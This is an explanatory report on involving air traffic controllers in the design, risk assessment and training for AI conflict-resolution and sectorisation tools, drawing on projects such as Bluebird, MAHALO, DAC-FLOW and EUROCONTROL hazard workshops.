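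Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet and another, at 33,000 feet, wants to climb to 37,000. The conflict tool predicts that the second will be well above the first before they meet. A continuous climb is legal if the prediction is right, but it may be wrong if the pilot responds slowly or the aircraft is heavy. A careful controller would stop the climb at 34,000 feet until the two have passed. If the tool's goal counts only predicted breaches of separation, the tool will rate both plans as equally safe and rank the continuous climb higher because it is more efficient.

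Engineers can build this principle into the definition of a valid solution. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Bluebird agent, which simulates each plan before using it. One of its checks assumes that radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last instruction for 15 minutes. Mallard rejects the plan if this would bring two aircraft too close together. UK controllers and instructors who walked through its decisions found the reasoning broadly familiar, and their comments led the team to refine how Mallard ranks possible solutions. Mallard is still at an early stage and depends on aircraft following predefined parallel lanes.

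Style is harder to express as a score. Kent and colleagues note that controllers expect tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, but optimised routes can look erratic. This fits the first round of Bluebird's tests, in which Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling technique. However, Hawk missed three exit levels, while Falcon delivered every aircraft to the next sector as agreed because its designers had made this a fixed condition.

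The instructors' written comments were specific enough for the developers to see what to change. When instructors tested Hawk again in August 2025, they graded it satisfactory in everything except safety. The grades are a rough measure, because each round had only three half-hour exercises.

### DAC-FLOW: operators score the algorithm's output

The developers of DAC-FLOW had operators judge the results while they were still changing the algorithm. The tool proposes new sector boundaries as traffic changes. A neural network trained on simulated traffic estimates the workload in each sector, and an optimiser searches for boundaries that spread the work evenly. *User Involvement in the Design of ML-Infused Systems* (Karahasanović, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) describes testing the tool with three experienced supervisors and flow managers from ENAV, the Italian service provider.

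The same three people took part in three rounds of online sessions, each up to three hours long, with the developers watching. In the first two rounds, they went through up to ten one-hour scenarios, each with a single change of boundaries. In the third, they went through two six-hour scenarios with five changes each. They scored sector arrangements that the developers had produced by giving different weights to factors such as an even workload. They influenced the goal but did not label the network's training data.

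The participants found the sector shapes workable, but traffic sometimes ran too close to the borders, which means extra coordination with neighbouring controllers. Earlier workshops and a literature review had not identified this as important enough to include in the goal. All three participants noticed it when they saw the traffic moving, which is a good reason to show operators early output as well as interview them.

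They disagreed much more about the weights. Their preferences for some arrangements varied widely, and Karahasanović and colleagues suggest showing the whole group the results and discussing why they differ. An average of three people's preferences would mean little, particularly if one of them was thinking of a different kind of traffic.

The sessions also took more preparation than the team expected. The participants were used to rule-based systems, and a brief explanation of machine learning in the first round was not enough, so the team added a presentation to the later training sessions. The participants kept commenting on the prototype's screen when the developers wanted scores for the algorithm. The facilitator let them finish before reminding them of the task. Some of these comments showed what information the participants needed to judge a sector at all, so the team extended the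 prototype twice.

Using the same people avoided repeated explanations, but it also meant adjusting the algorithm to three employees of one service provider. The study shows that operators can find a missing goal, but showing that the new boundaries reduced workload would still require a trial with controllers working the sectors.

### MAHALO: advice in the controller's own style

If controllers prefer different solutions, a tool could adapt to each of them. Researchers use the term strategic conformance for advice that matches the user's own way of solving problems. In an earlier project, MUFASA, 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often than other advice, and responded to them faster. But a replay exists only for a conflict the controller has already solved, so MAHALO tried to model controllers' preferences.

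Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part and analyse the results of 32, of whom 18 were in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (A later paper, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), gives the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.) Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand: six scenarios, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent in 18 runs based on two of those scenarios. In each run, the agent advised turning one aircraft. The researchers varied two things:

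- **The source of the advice.** It came from a personal model of the controller's earlier solutions, a group model, or an optimised model that used no controllers' data and aimed to avoid conflicts with small detours.
- **The amount of explanation.** Controllers saw a line showing the new heading, or the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both of these with a text that included the intended passing distance.

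Controllers could accept the advice, adjust it or choose something else. Their ratings of how far they agreed with it did not consistently favour the personal model:

| Trial and conflict | Passing distance of the optimised advice | Advice with the higher agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
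| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

This doesn't show a difference between Italians and Swedes, because the optimised model changed too. In Italy, it proposed early, gentle turns with a fairly small passing distance, while in Sweden it acted later and left a larger one. Passing distance does seem to matter, since controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the optimised advice generally responded to it more favourably. However, the researchers formed these groups after seeing the controllers' margins. Only some of their many comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those significant results went the other way. Letting controllers adjust the passing distance is therefore promising, but the trial did not test it.

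The personal models were also rather weak imitations of the controllers. Six solutions per scenario were too few for machine learning, so the researchers based the models on patterns they looked for in each controller's choices. A few controllers were very consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it or how far apart the two aircraft passed. In conflict A in Italy, when controllers saw only the line, they rated the "personal" advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. The trial may therefore underestimate the benefit of a good match.

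The amount of explanation had no significant main effect, and more explanation sometimes lowered agreement. Westin and colleagues suggest that showing the intended passing distance helped controllers see that it differed from the distance they preferred. If so, lower acceptance could mean that the explanation worked. The two analyses included only 18 and 14 controllers, so the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

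Controllers need some way to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, so Cocchioni and colleagues go too far when they conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. According to CORDIS, MAHALO's controllers were less keen to base decisions on the system's advice without inspecting it first.

### Measuring disagreement between experts

Suppose two controllers each judge whether 100 of the conflict tool's advisories are acceptable, and they agree on 80. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each accepted half the advisories at random, they would both accept about 25 and both reject about 25, so chance agreement is 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining gap the two controllers closed:

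kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same 80 agreements would be much less reassuring if each controller had accepted 90 of the 100 advisories. Chance agreement would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, and kappa would fall slightly below zero. All 80 agreements would be acceptances, so the team would have no agreed example of unacceptable advice to give the model.

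Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors ranked the runs fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.59 between their scores, and were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. The correlation is not comparable with a kappa of 0.6, because two instructors can rank runs in the same order even if one is much stricter. The instructors all worked at the same college, so controllers from different centres might agree less.

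A team short of experts might use a language model to judge the advice instead. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, of 0.60 between such a judge and a human expert over 180 outputs. But the expert could see the model's scores while scoring, which probably raised the agreement. The study also used only one expert, so it could not establish how closely two people would have agreed.

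When controllers disagree, averaging their answers can be dangerous. If one would turn an aircraft 15 degrees left and the other 15 degrees right, the average is to continue straight into the conflict. A majority vote avoids this but does not show why they disagree. Kent and colleagues propose recording the solutions controllers would prefer to Mallard's and when they would use them. If one controller knows that the next sector is busy, the model needs that information. If one has overlooked an aircraft, the team should correct the label. If they differ only in the margins they prefer, the tool could offer a setting.

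Having controllers score the cases separately before they discuss them helps keep the most senior person from deciding every answer. The team should also show each controller some of the cases twice, because a controller who gives different answers to the same case may not have a stable style to copy, as MAHALO found.

### Copying habits and capping performance

A model that imitates controllers also learns their habits. If the controllers in one sector still leave 8 miles between aircraft because their old radar, since replaced, was less precise, the model will recommend 8 miles too. It may also learn choices that controllers made when they were tired. But a model that applies good habits consistently could do better than the average controller without discovering anything new.

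Engineers can instead try to infer the goal behind the operators' actions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes its appeal for particle accelerators, where operators judge what makes a "good" beam by intuition built up over decades. But many goals can explain the same actions. A controller who turns an aircraft early may want a wide margin, or may want to finish one task before starting the next. More recordings of the same kind may not show which explanation is right, but the controller can often tell the engineers.

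Designers can also avoid guessing people's goal by having them choose between pairs of solutions. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a score that engineers had written for drone manoeuvres matched a person's choices only 60.7 percent of the time, excluding ties, while random choice would match about half. The figure does not carry over to air traffic, because acrobatics are judged largely by how they look and only one person made the choices. The result is still a reason to check a score against experts' choices before training a model on it.

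Basing a system on operators' methods can also limit what it achieves. Mallard chooses from a library of known solutions and cannot invent a new kind of manoeuvre. Its designers accepted this limit so that controllers could follow its reasoning. Falcon has more freedom but, in its first tests, produced solutions that instructors found less like the techniques they teach. A better solution helps only if controllers use it. In MAHALO and a related project, ARTIMATION, controllers rejected some valid solutions because these did not fit their own strategy, according to the *Guidelines* by Cocchioni and colleagues.

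The Italian results suggest that controllers can accept optimised advice. But the controllers also rated this advice as closer to what they would have done, so the results do not show that they would accept a good solution they would never have considered. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system should aim for the best solution, take account of the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any departure from them. They also advise checking personalised advice against performance targets, because closely imitating one controller may make the traffic flow worse.

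For the conflict tool, controllers could agree on limits that apply to everyone, such as requiring every plan to remain safe if radio contact fails. The optimiser would search for the best solution within those limits, and each controller could adjust the passing distance above a fixed minimum. The team could then compare the delay and number of instructions in the tool's solutions with those in recorded solutions. If the tool does no better, it may still save controllers time in a busy hour, but the service provider should not expect it to reduce delays by finding better routes.

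## Risk assessment: how operators help to find hazards

A conflict tool that proposes good solutions can still make a sector less safe. *Identification of Hazards*, EUROCONTROL's guidance on running hazard sessions, gives the example of controllers who rely too heavily on an alerting system that works well. An engineer who checks how each part of the system might fail would probably miss this, because nothing has failed. Controllers are more likely to spot it, since they know which checks they would be tempted to skip.

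### How a safety assessment runs

Assessing a change to a control room takes five steps, though official methods divide them differently. The team first describes the change, including the people and procedures it affects, and then looks for hazards. It rates how severe the consequences of each hazard could be and how likely they are, and uses these ratings to set safety requirements. Finally, it gathers evidence that the system meets these requirements, initially from tests and simulations and later from live operation.

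EUROCONTROL's method starts risk assessment when development starts. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), the manual for the first stage, says the purpose of that stage is to determine how safe the system needs to be. A team that decides this only after the supplier has built the tool will be tempted to choose a safety level that the tool already meets.

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to assess any change to their functional system, meaning their people, procedures and equipment. The assessment must cover planned degraded modes, in which part of the system is not working. In the United States, the FAA runs the air traffic service itself and imposes a similar duty through its own orders and safety manual. A panel assesses the risks, and the results go into a Safety Risk Management Document. Members of Congress asked about this document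 for SMART.

### HAZOP: applying guide words to each task

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came from the chemical industry. A group takes one step of a task at a time, agrees on its purpose and applies a list of guide words to it. For each deviation that seems possible, the group discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends a change if the safeguards look too weak. *Individual and Group Approaches to Human Error Identification* (Shorrock, 2003) gives a list adapted to human tasks, including "no action", "wrong action", "more time", "less information" and "out of sequence".

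Suppose the group applies "more time" to the step where the conflict tool displays an advisory. The engineer can name the causes, such as delayed radar data or an overloaded processor, and may assume that the controller will ignore a late advisory. The controller knows that by then they would probably have told one aircraft to pass behind the other. If the late advisory proposes that the second aircraft pass behind the first, the two turns may cancel out. The controller might add that in busy traffic they speak to the pilot first and enter the instruction afterwards, so the tool uses an outdated plan for several seconds.

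Operators are also useful when the group lists safeguards. Shorrock's report includes part of a worksheet for Co-space, a project in which controllers could ask a pilot to keep a set distance behind another aircraft. One hazard was that the controller might identify the wrong aircraft to follow. The group listed eight safeguards, of which five depended on a pilot or controller confirming or noticing something and two were last-minute alarms. The group still ranked the risk as unacceptable, though the ranking was only illustrative. The group needs a controller to judge whether anyone would have time to notice the mistake on a busy afternoon, because an engineer can't tell that from the number of safeguards.

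### STPA: looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from who controls what. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), it can find hazards that arise when components work correctly but interact badly, for example because of poor timing or a wrong assumption. Thomas (2019) sets out four steps in an introduction to the method:

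| Step | What analysts do for the conflict tool | What a controller can add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Name the losses, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close | Hazards that radar data would not show, such as a controller losing track of the traffic |
| Model the control structure | Draw the tool advising the controller and the controller instructing pilots, with the feedback each receives | Missing links, such as a planner who reads advisories aloud to a colleague |
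| Identify unsafe control actions | Ask when it would be dangerous to omit an action, take it, take it too early or late, or stop it too soon | Traffic situations in which a normally safe action is dangerous |
| Identify loss scenarios | Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it | Reasons why a competent colleague would accept a bad advisory |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides an unsafe control action into five parts: the source, the type, the action, the context and the hazard it leads to. For the conflict tool, one might read: "The controller (source) gives (type) the proposed turn (action) while a third aircraft is near the new track (context), bringing two aircraft too close together (hazard)." In the loss scenario, the tool solves the original conflict, the controller checks the two aircraft involved and the pilot flies the turn correctly.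 But the tool accounted for only those two aircraft, while the controller assumed it had accounted for all the traffic.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that fault trees and similar older techniques concentrate on failures and cope poorly with human performance. They add that the safety of an AI component depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it. Placke (2013) makes a related case for using STPA in air traffic management, where controllers will increasingly supervise automation instead of controlling aircraft directly.

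These are good reasons to expect STPA to find more, but they don't show that it does. A fair test would have similar groups of controllers analyse the same tool with different methods. STPA also takes a lot of time and training, and *Improving System Safety in Aviation* points out that it relies heavily on expert judgement. Harkleroad (2013), writing for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that US safety panels are free to use STPA and considers it useful mainly during early concept development. At that stage, the team can still change the division of work that the analysis examines.

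### Three hazards of the conflict tool

The two methods describe the same three hazards rather differently:

| Hazard | In a HAZOP | In STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory arrives late | "More time": the controller has already started to solve the conflict | The tool gives an advisory after the controller has instructed one of the pilots |
| The advisory creates a third conflict | "Wrong action", if anybody thinks of it, since the turn does separate the original pair | The tool proposes a turn while another aircraft is near the new track |
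| Advisories disappear in heavy traffic | "No action": the tool runs out of time or finds no solution | The tool stops giving advisories while conflicts remain |

For the late advisory, the team could write:

> When the controller enters an instruction for either aircraft, the tool shall remove the advisory within one second and recalculate before proposing another.

The rule does not cover the seconds between speaking and typing, which also need a working procedure. But if the control room's software already receives the controller's entries, programmers could add the rule after the build at a moderate cost.

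The third conflict calls for a stronger requirement:

> Every proposed manoeuvre shall keep the aircraft at least the minimum distance from all other traffic for the next ten minutes, including traffic outside the sector.

Suppose the team trained the model on pairs of aircraft and discovers this hazard after building it. The easy repair is a filter that blocks any proposal that would bring either aircraft too close to a third. If each other aircraft independently has a 5 percent chance of being in the way, a proposal passes the filter 81 percent of the time with 6 aircraft in the sector (0.95⁴, because four aircraft are outside the pair), but only 44 percent of the time with 18 (0.95¹⁶). The filter prevents conflicts with a third aircraft, but it also blocks many advisories in heavy traffic, when controllers most need them.

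A proper repair would mean preparing new training data, training a different model, repeating the tests and rewriting the safety argument. The project probably could not afford to add this requirement late. Meeting it at the concept stage would have meant choosing a different kind of model and data, which also costs money, but far less than building the tool twice.

The disappearing advisories lead to a third requirement:

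> If the tool finds no safe solution, it shall keep the conflict marked and display "no solution". If it stops checking for conflicts, it shall alert both controllers within five seconds.

An engineer may know that an empty screen can mean either that there are no conflicts or that the calculation did not finish. Controllers can warn the team that, after a few weeks of reliable service, they would probably assume there were no conflicts. A message giving the reason for an empty screen is fairly easy to add if the software already records that reason, but planning for what controllers do after reading it is harder.

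### Handover and degraded operation

*Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023), from the European research project SafeTeam, warns that in degraded operation, when part of the system is out of use, controllers could have to return to their old way of working. An emergency on board an aircraft at the same time would raise their workload further.

Suppose the service provider raises the sector's limit from 16 aircraft to 20 when controllers have the conflict tool. Each aircraft spends ten minutes in the sector, so when it is full, two leave every minute and two replace them. If the tool fails and the neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop sending traffic, the number stays at 20 until they do, then takes two more minutes to fall to 16. For seven minutes, the controllers have more aircraft than the provider considers safe without the tool.

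The engineer can do this calculation, but the controllers should question the five-minute estimate. The neighbouring sectors may be full too, or the planner may be too busy helping with conflicts to phone them. If ten minutes is more realistic, the excess lasts for twelve minutes. The safety requirement might then be a lower traffic limit, a second independent conflict detector, or an agreed procedure for closing the sector to new traffic.

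The assessment should also cover the moment the controller takes over. The University of York team behind WIZARD considers situational awareness particularly important in handovers between a person and a tool. A controller who has followed every aircraft can continue almost at once, but one who has been approving advisories may first have to work out why several aircraft are on unusual headings. If the assessment team lists "the controller takes over" as a safeguard on a worksheet, it therefore also needs to state what the controller must know, where they can find it and how long they have.

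### What hazard sessions with controllers have found

Published hazard counts are easier to find for conventional software than for AI. One of the better-documented sessions concerned a rule-based conflict alert at Semmerzake, a Belgian military control centre. Military aircraft often fly close together on purpose, which triggered the alert so frequently that controllers usually kept it switched off. Engineers proposed several changes, including recognising formations and cutting the prediction time from five minutes to two.

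EUROCONTROL (2009) describes a two-day workshop on these changes with four senior controllers, members of the Belgian air staff, and technical and safety experts. They split into two groups, read a scenario and suggested hazards for about half an hour, using a checklist of prompts such as "total loss", "too late" and "misunderstood", and then combined their lists. They had time for only four of the seven scenarios but found 27 hazards. Of these, 16 would make the alert less useful than intended, and 11 could make the operation less safe than it would be without the alert. The participants proposed remedies for 16 of the 27 hazards, including 12 of the 13 they rated more severe.

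One hazard came from a proposed improvement. Radar processing sometimes shows one aircraft as two, and the new software would suppress the resulting false alerts. But if a controller or pilot accidentally used the same transponder code for two real aircraft, the software might treat them as one and suppress a genuine alert. The existing system warned controllers about duplicate codes, and workshop participants also proposed an extra check in the new software.

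The same hazards increasingly recurred in later scenarios, so EUROCONTROL thought the list probably covered part of the remaining scenarios too. That is possible, but *Identification of Hazards* cautions that participants who run out of ideas may just be stuck on certain types of hazard. It recommends a short break after every half hour. EUROCONTROL itself advised that a full assessment should cover the remaining scenarios.

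Shorrock compared HAZOP with TRACEr-lite, in which a single analyst uses a detailed description of the task and a classification of human errors. The comparison covered three projects, including CORA 2, a planned tool that would offer controllers ranked solutions to conflicts. The HAZOP groups found about 42 percent of the controller errors that the analyst found, while the analyst found about 91 percent of those the groups found. A full study of the main controller tasks in CORA 2 would have taken an estimated 26.5 person-days with HAZOP and 16 with TRACEr-lite.

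These figures seem to favour the analyst, but they do not show that a project can manage without operators. The groups had time for only one or two tasks per project and concentrated on errors with serious consequences. They also found pilot errors, which the analyst's method did not cover. In the Co-space study, a controller also helped the analyst describe the task. Shorrock recommends a short HAZOP first, to find the critical tasks, followed by the analyst's more detailed work, with operational specialists reviewing the results.

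A more recent session concerned HAIKU's AI assistant for tower controllers, which suggests the order of landings and take-offs. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe reviews by a human factors specialist, a designer, an AI developer and one or more users who had tried the concept. The reviewers charted the exchange between controller and AI and asked what would happen if something changed:

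- If the connection failed, the order on the screen would stop updating, so controllers need to see whether the connection is working.
- If a flying school's aircraft arrived unannounced, the assistant would leave it out, so the software needs a way to include aircraft that controllers add by hand.
- If the order changed during a shift handover, the incoming controller might not understand it, so the handover checklist needs a short briefing on the assistant.

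All three are ordinary events at an airport, and the AI may be working perfectly in the last one. The team also carried out a HAZOP, but the paper does not report its results or the number of hazards. Each analysis typically took one to five days plus preparation, which is modest for a development project.

SafeOPS, another European project, examined an AI tool that predicts when a pilot will abandon a landing and climb away. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) reports on eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022, in which users helped look for design issues that could cause safety or usability problems. One difficulty was that the tool predicts a probability, while controllers are used to more definite information, and it is not obvious what they should do differently at 85 percent than at 80. The workshops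 were closer to a design review than a HAZOP, and the report groups the feedback by theme.

The number of hazards found in a session is not a reliable measure of how dangerous a tool is, because a poor session may find few. None of these studies followed a tool into service to see which hazards occurred, so they show that controllers can find plausible problems but not how many problems controllers miss.

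### Why the design group should not be the only reviewers

*Identification of Hazards* considers it essential that the controllers and pilots in a hazard session have not worked on the design, because people who helped to develop something are usually bad at playing devil's advocate against it. It also advises against inviting the participants' superiors. This is a problem for early involvement, because the controllers who know the tool best have become less suitable for criticising it.

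A project can solve this by having the controllers who help with the design explain why they made each choice, while a second group looks for what could go wrong. The guidance recommends four to six people for this second group, including a controller, a pilot and a moderator, and its sample programme takes one morning. Three sessions, each with a different controller, would take 1.5 days of controllers' time in total.

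The guidance recommends open brainstorming before a systematic review of functions and failures, because people who have just done the review tend to keep thinking in its terms. An early session can use a fairly rough description if its purpose is to choose between design options. For the conflict tool, an hour spent discussing whether the AI should propose solutions or only mark unsafe headings could be more useful than a week spent on the wording of an advisory.

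### Where operators' judgement is weak

Controllers are poor judges of how likely rare events are. *Identification of Hazards* calls their mental estimates of risk "insufficiently reliable" and tells moderators to collect every hazard without asking how likely it is. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million hours of work at a sector, a controller who works 1,500 hours a year for 20 years, or 30,000 hours in total, has only about a 3 percent chance of ever seeing it. The fact that a controller has never seen a failure is therefore almost no evidence that it is acceptably rare.

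Rating the severity of a hazard can also be difficult. Participants in the Semmerzake workshop tried to use a five-level scale, from an accident to no immediate effect on safety, but gave up because time was short and the outcome of a hazard depended on other conditions, such as the surrounding traffic. The controllers also had trouble judging failures of an alert that they rarely used. The organisers settled for high and low severity, which was enough to decide what to discuss next but not to set a numerical safety target. EUROCONTROL thought a more accurate classification would help to produce a complete safety case. Controllers can describe what would happen in a given situation, while analysts use traffic records and tests to estimate how often that situation occurs.

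A new AI tool can fail in ways that nobody in the room has experienced. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that aviation's existing requirements grew out of decades of incidents and operating experience, and suggests that this approach is unlikely to keep up with AI. Structured prompts such as "no action" or "stopped too soon" help to some extent, because they make people consider failures they have not seen. However, controllers cannot learn from a prompt how a particular model behaves, for example that it does worse when the wind changes, so the developers have to bring examples of its actual mistakes.

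Software can also suggest hazards. In a limited manufacturing case, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured workflow with a language model reduced experts' effort but produced a less complete list of hazards than the experts did alone. Newer models may do better. Even so, the moderator should probably wait until after the session to show participants a software-generated list, since *Identification of Hazards* warns that specific examples can narrow their imagination.

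Controllers may overestimate how well they could take over if the tool failed, which is perhaps their most dangerous misjudgement. They are understandably confident because they handle traffic without the tool today, but today they follow that traffic continuously. After years with the tool, they may also have lost some skill. The team can test their confidence by staging failures with a prototype, for example by delaying one advisory by two minutes, hiding a third aircraft from the tool, and switching the tool off without warning at the busiest moment. A Wizard-of-Oz prototype would allow some of these tests before the model exists.

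The team should record how long controllers take to notice each failure and regain control, and compare these times with what they predicted beforehand. Success in a small trial is only weak evidence that controllers can take over safely. If 20 controllers each face one failure and all recover in time, the true rate of unsuccessful takeovers could still be 14 percent, because at that rate all 20 would recover about one time in 20. Controllers will also be more alert than usual if they suspect that the team is about to cause a failure. If a few controllers failed to notice that the tool had stopped, that would be much stronger evidence, and would give the team a reason to change the design.

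## Training: defining the operator's new job before the tool is finished

Engineers train the model on recordings of past traffic, and instructors teach controllers to work with it. Each time engineers retrain the model, some of what controllers learned about its behaviour may stop being true. Instructors also have to prepare controllers for when the tool fails.

### From a list of tasks to a test

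A training needs analysis works out what people must learn when their job changes. Instructors and operators usually do it together, in five steps:

1. List the tasks of the job before and after the change.
2. Compare the lists to find skills that are new, altered or about to fall out of use.
3. Set a standard of competence for each skill that people will still need: what they must do, in what conditions and how well.
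4. Choose a method, such as a briefing for facts or a simulator for decisions under time pressure.
5. Test whether people meet the standard, and change the course or the tool if they do not.

The first step needs operators because much of the job may not be written down. SafeTeam studied Victor5, an AI assistant that flags possible conflicts and was due to estimate how complex the traffic in each sector would become. Its main intended user was the control room supervisor, whose many tasks vary with local conditions and aren't documented anywhere. The team listed five that concern staffing, from receiving the plan of sector openings to restricting traffic when too few controllers are available. It concluded that supervisors would have to learn to interpret the new complexity measure and might need some training on where the data came from, and it expected some users to lose manual skills.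 The team did this work in March 2023, before upgrading the tool, so its forecast that training would be much simpler than for other air traffic systems was a guess.

Skills that fall out of use are the easiest to overlook, because controllers can operate the tool without them. IFATCA's *System-Based Air Traffic Controller Licence Concept* (2024) gives the example of paper flight strips, which helped controllers form a mental picture of the traffic. Controllers with electronic strips do not want paper back, but they have lost that aid. An analyst who just crossed "update the paper strips" off the task list would miss this loss.

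For the third step, ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, already has a competency framework. According to IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), the behaviours it lists include noticing that equipment has degraded, assessing the effects, and creating a solution when no procedure exists. The list is sensible, but a service provider still has to decide how quickly a controller must notice the degradation, and with how many aircraft in the sector.

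### Why delivery is too late

Instructors cannot teach a tool's limits until somebody has found them. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn when to rely on their present tools from daily use and from colleagues on the same watch, but on a new tool's first day no colleague has that experience. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training on the strengths and limitations of AI agents. For that training, developers have to record during testing where the model fails, in terms a controller would recognise. An instructor needs to know, for example, that the predictions get worse for climbing aircraft in strong winds, which an average error across all flights would not show.

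The course also takes a long time to prepare and deliver. Instructors must learn the tool first, and the simulator must reproduce the tool's failures as well as its normal behaviour. In the EU, the competent authority approves training courses, assessment methods and the schemes units use to keep controllers competent, according to EASA's *ATCO.AR.A.001 Scope*.

Suppose a provider has to train 300 controllers on the conflict tool, six at a time, in a three-day course. That takes 50 courses and 150 simulator days, or 30 weeks. If the engineers retrain the model at the end of week 20, about 200 controllers will have learned how the old version behaves. By the end of the courses, the first group will have waited more than six months to use the tool, so those controllers will need a refresher before it enters service.

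When time runs short, project teams are tempted to use training to make up for faults in the design. If the tool gives poor advice near storms, adding a warning to the course is quicker than changing the model. This saves the supplier money, but the provider loses controllers' time every year, 150 hours for even a half-hour module. The warning also helps only if controllers remember it during a storm, when they have the least time to think.

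Since 1979, IFATCA's policy has been to fit training to each stage of a new system's introduction. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens in practice. For example, the lawmakers' question about staff training for SMART has no public answer.

### Turning a training burden into a design change

An instructor who joins at the requirements stage can go through a draft design and ask what each feature would oblige controllers to learn. Some of the answers will be cheaper to fix in the design. For the conflict tool, the discussion might produce this list:

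| What instructors would have to teach | Possible design change | What controllers still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories are unreliable once a pilot leaves the cleared route to avoid a storm | Grey out advisories for aircraft that are off their cleared routes | What grey means, and how to handle those aircraft without advice |
| The tool does not know when military areas are closed, so check every turn against the list | Supply the closure times to the tool | What to do if the supply of data stops |
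| Each of 12 error codes has its own meaning | Display the reason in words | Which failures require less traffic |

The prototypes NATS showed to controllers have a related purpose, to reduce the sector-specific knowledge a licence requires. One group saw basic screen layouts in February 2024, and another saw a revised set in May. NATS reports that the comments on screens, workflow and procedures led to rapid changes, but not how much training time the changes would save.

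Designing a tool so that controllers need to know less can also leave them unprepared when it fails. If the screen tells them where flights usually come into conflict, they may not know this when the screen goes blank. Not having to memorise error codes carries no such risk, because controllers don't need them to control traffic. Instructors can therefore cut most facts that concern only the tool, but should be much more careful about cutting knowledge of the traffic.

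### Three skills for the conflict tool

Controllers using the conflict tool would need at least three skills that the current course does not test in this form. The numbers below are examples, which a provider would have to adjust after trying them.

| Skill | Sample standard | Sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an advisory under time pressure | With 12 to 18 aircraft in the sector, decides within 90 seconds and never sends an unsafe advisory to a pilot | 40 advisories over several sessions, 10 of them unsafe, for example because of a third aircraft |
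| Recognising conditions outside the tool's data | Within two minutes of the first request to avoid a storm, stops relying on advice for the affected aircraft and tells the other controller | A storm develops during an ordinary exercise while the tool keeps giving plausible advice |
| Working the sector without the tool | After a failure with 20 aircraft, keeps them all apart, reduces the number to 16 within 12 minutes and works at that level for half an hour | The instructor switches the tool off without warning |

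The first test has too few cases to justify withholding anyone's licence. A controller who catches 95 percent of unsafe advisories has only a 60 percent chance of catching all ten, while one who catches 80 percent still has an 11 percent chance. But the results are useful sooner if instructors pool them. If most of the controllers miss the same unsafe advisory, the display is probably at fault, and more classroom training is the wrong remedy.

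For the second skill, the provider has to decide how much controllers should know about machine learning. IFATCA reported in 2025 that controllers receive no formal training in it and do not want to be taught programming. It asked whether they need to learn about topics such as overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. For the conflict tool, it would probably be enough for controllers to know that the recordings contain few storms and what wrong advice looks like.

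A course on bad inputs can be short. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026) describes a half-day course for eight experienced Swedish controllers on recognising cyberattacks that exploit weaknesses in ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The course is a reasonable model for a storm exercise, though eight participants can give only a rough idea of how well such a course works.

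For the third skill, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* offers a template. Its simulation has three eight-minute phases, the first with a high level of automation, the second with roughly today's tools, and the third with automation that malfunctions. Throughout, there are more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. Separating the last two phases is a good idea, because a controller may cope well without advice but badly with wrong advice. However, instructors should vary the order of the phases so that they can distinguish the effect of the malfunction from the effect of 16 minutes' hard work. The simulation tests the controller, so a simulator trial of the system needs a different design.

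### Evidence on the loss of manual skill

A controller might take over badly because they stopped following the traffic that day, or because they lost the skill over several years. Refresher training addresses the second problem but may do little for the first.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues studied the first problem by having people perform a simulated air traffic control task with either a lower or a higher degree of automation to help them detect conflicts. When the automation missed a conflict, people with the lower degree resolved it faster. Participants in such an experiment don't have years of skill to lose, so the other group's delay more likely reflects how the automation changed their attention. In its 2026 report, IFATCA's working group similarly expects controllers to lose skills if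 tools take over conflict management without keeping them engaged in planning and monitoring. The group presents no new data for this, but if it is right, the remedy depends partly on how work is divided between controllers and tools, which the project decides at the concept stage.

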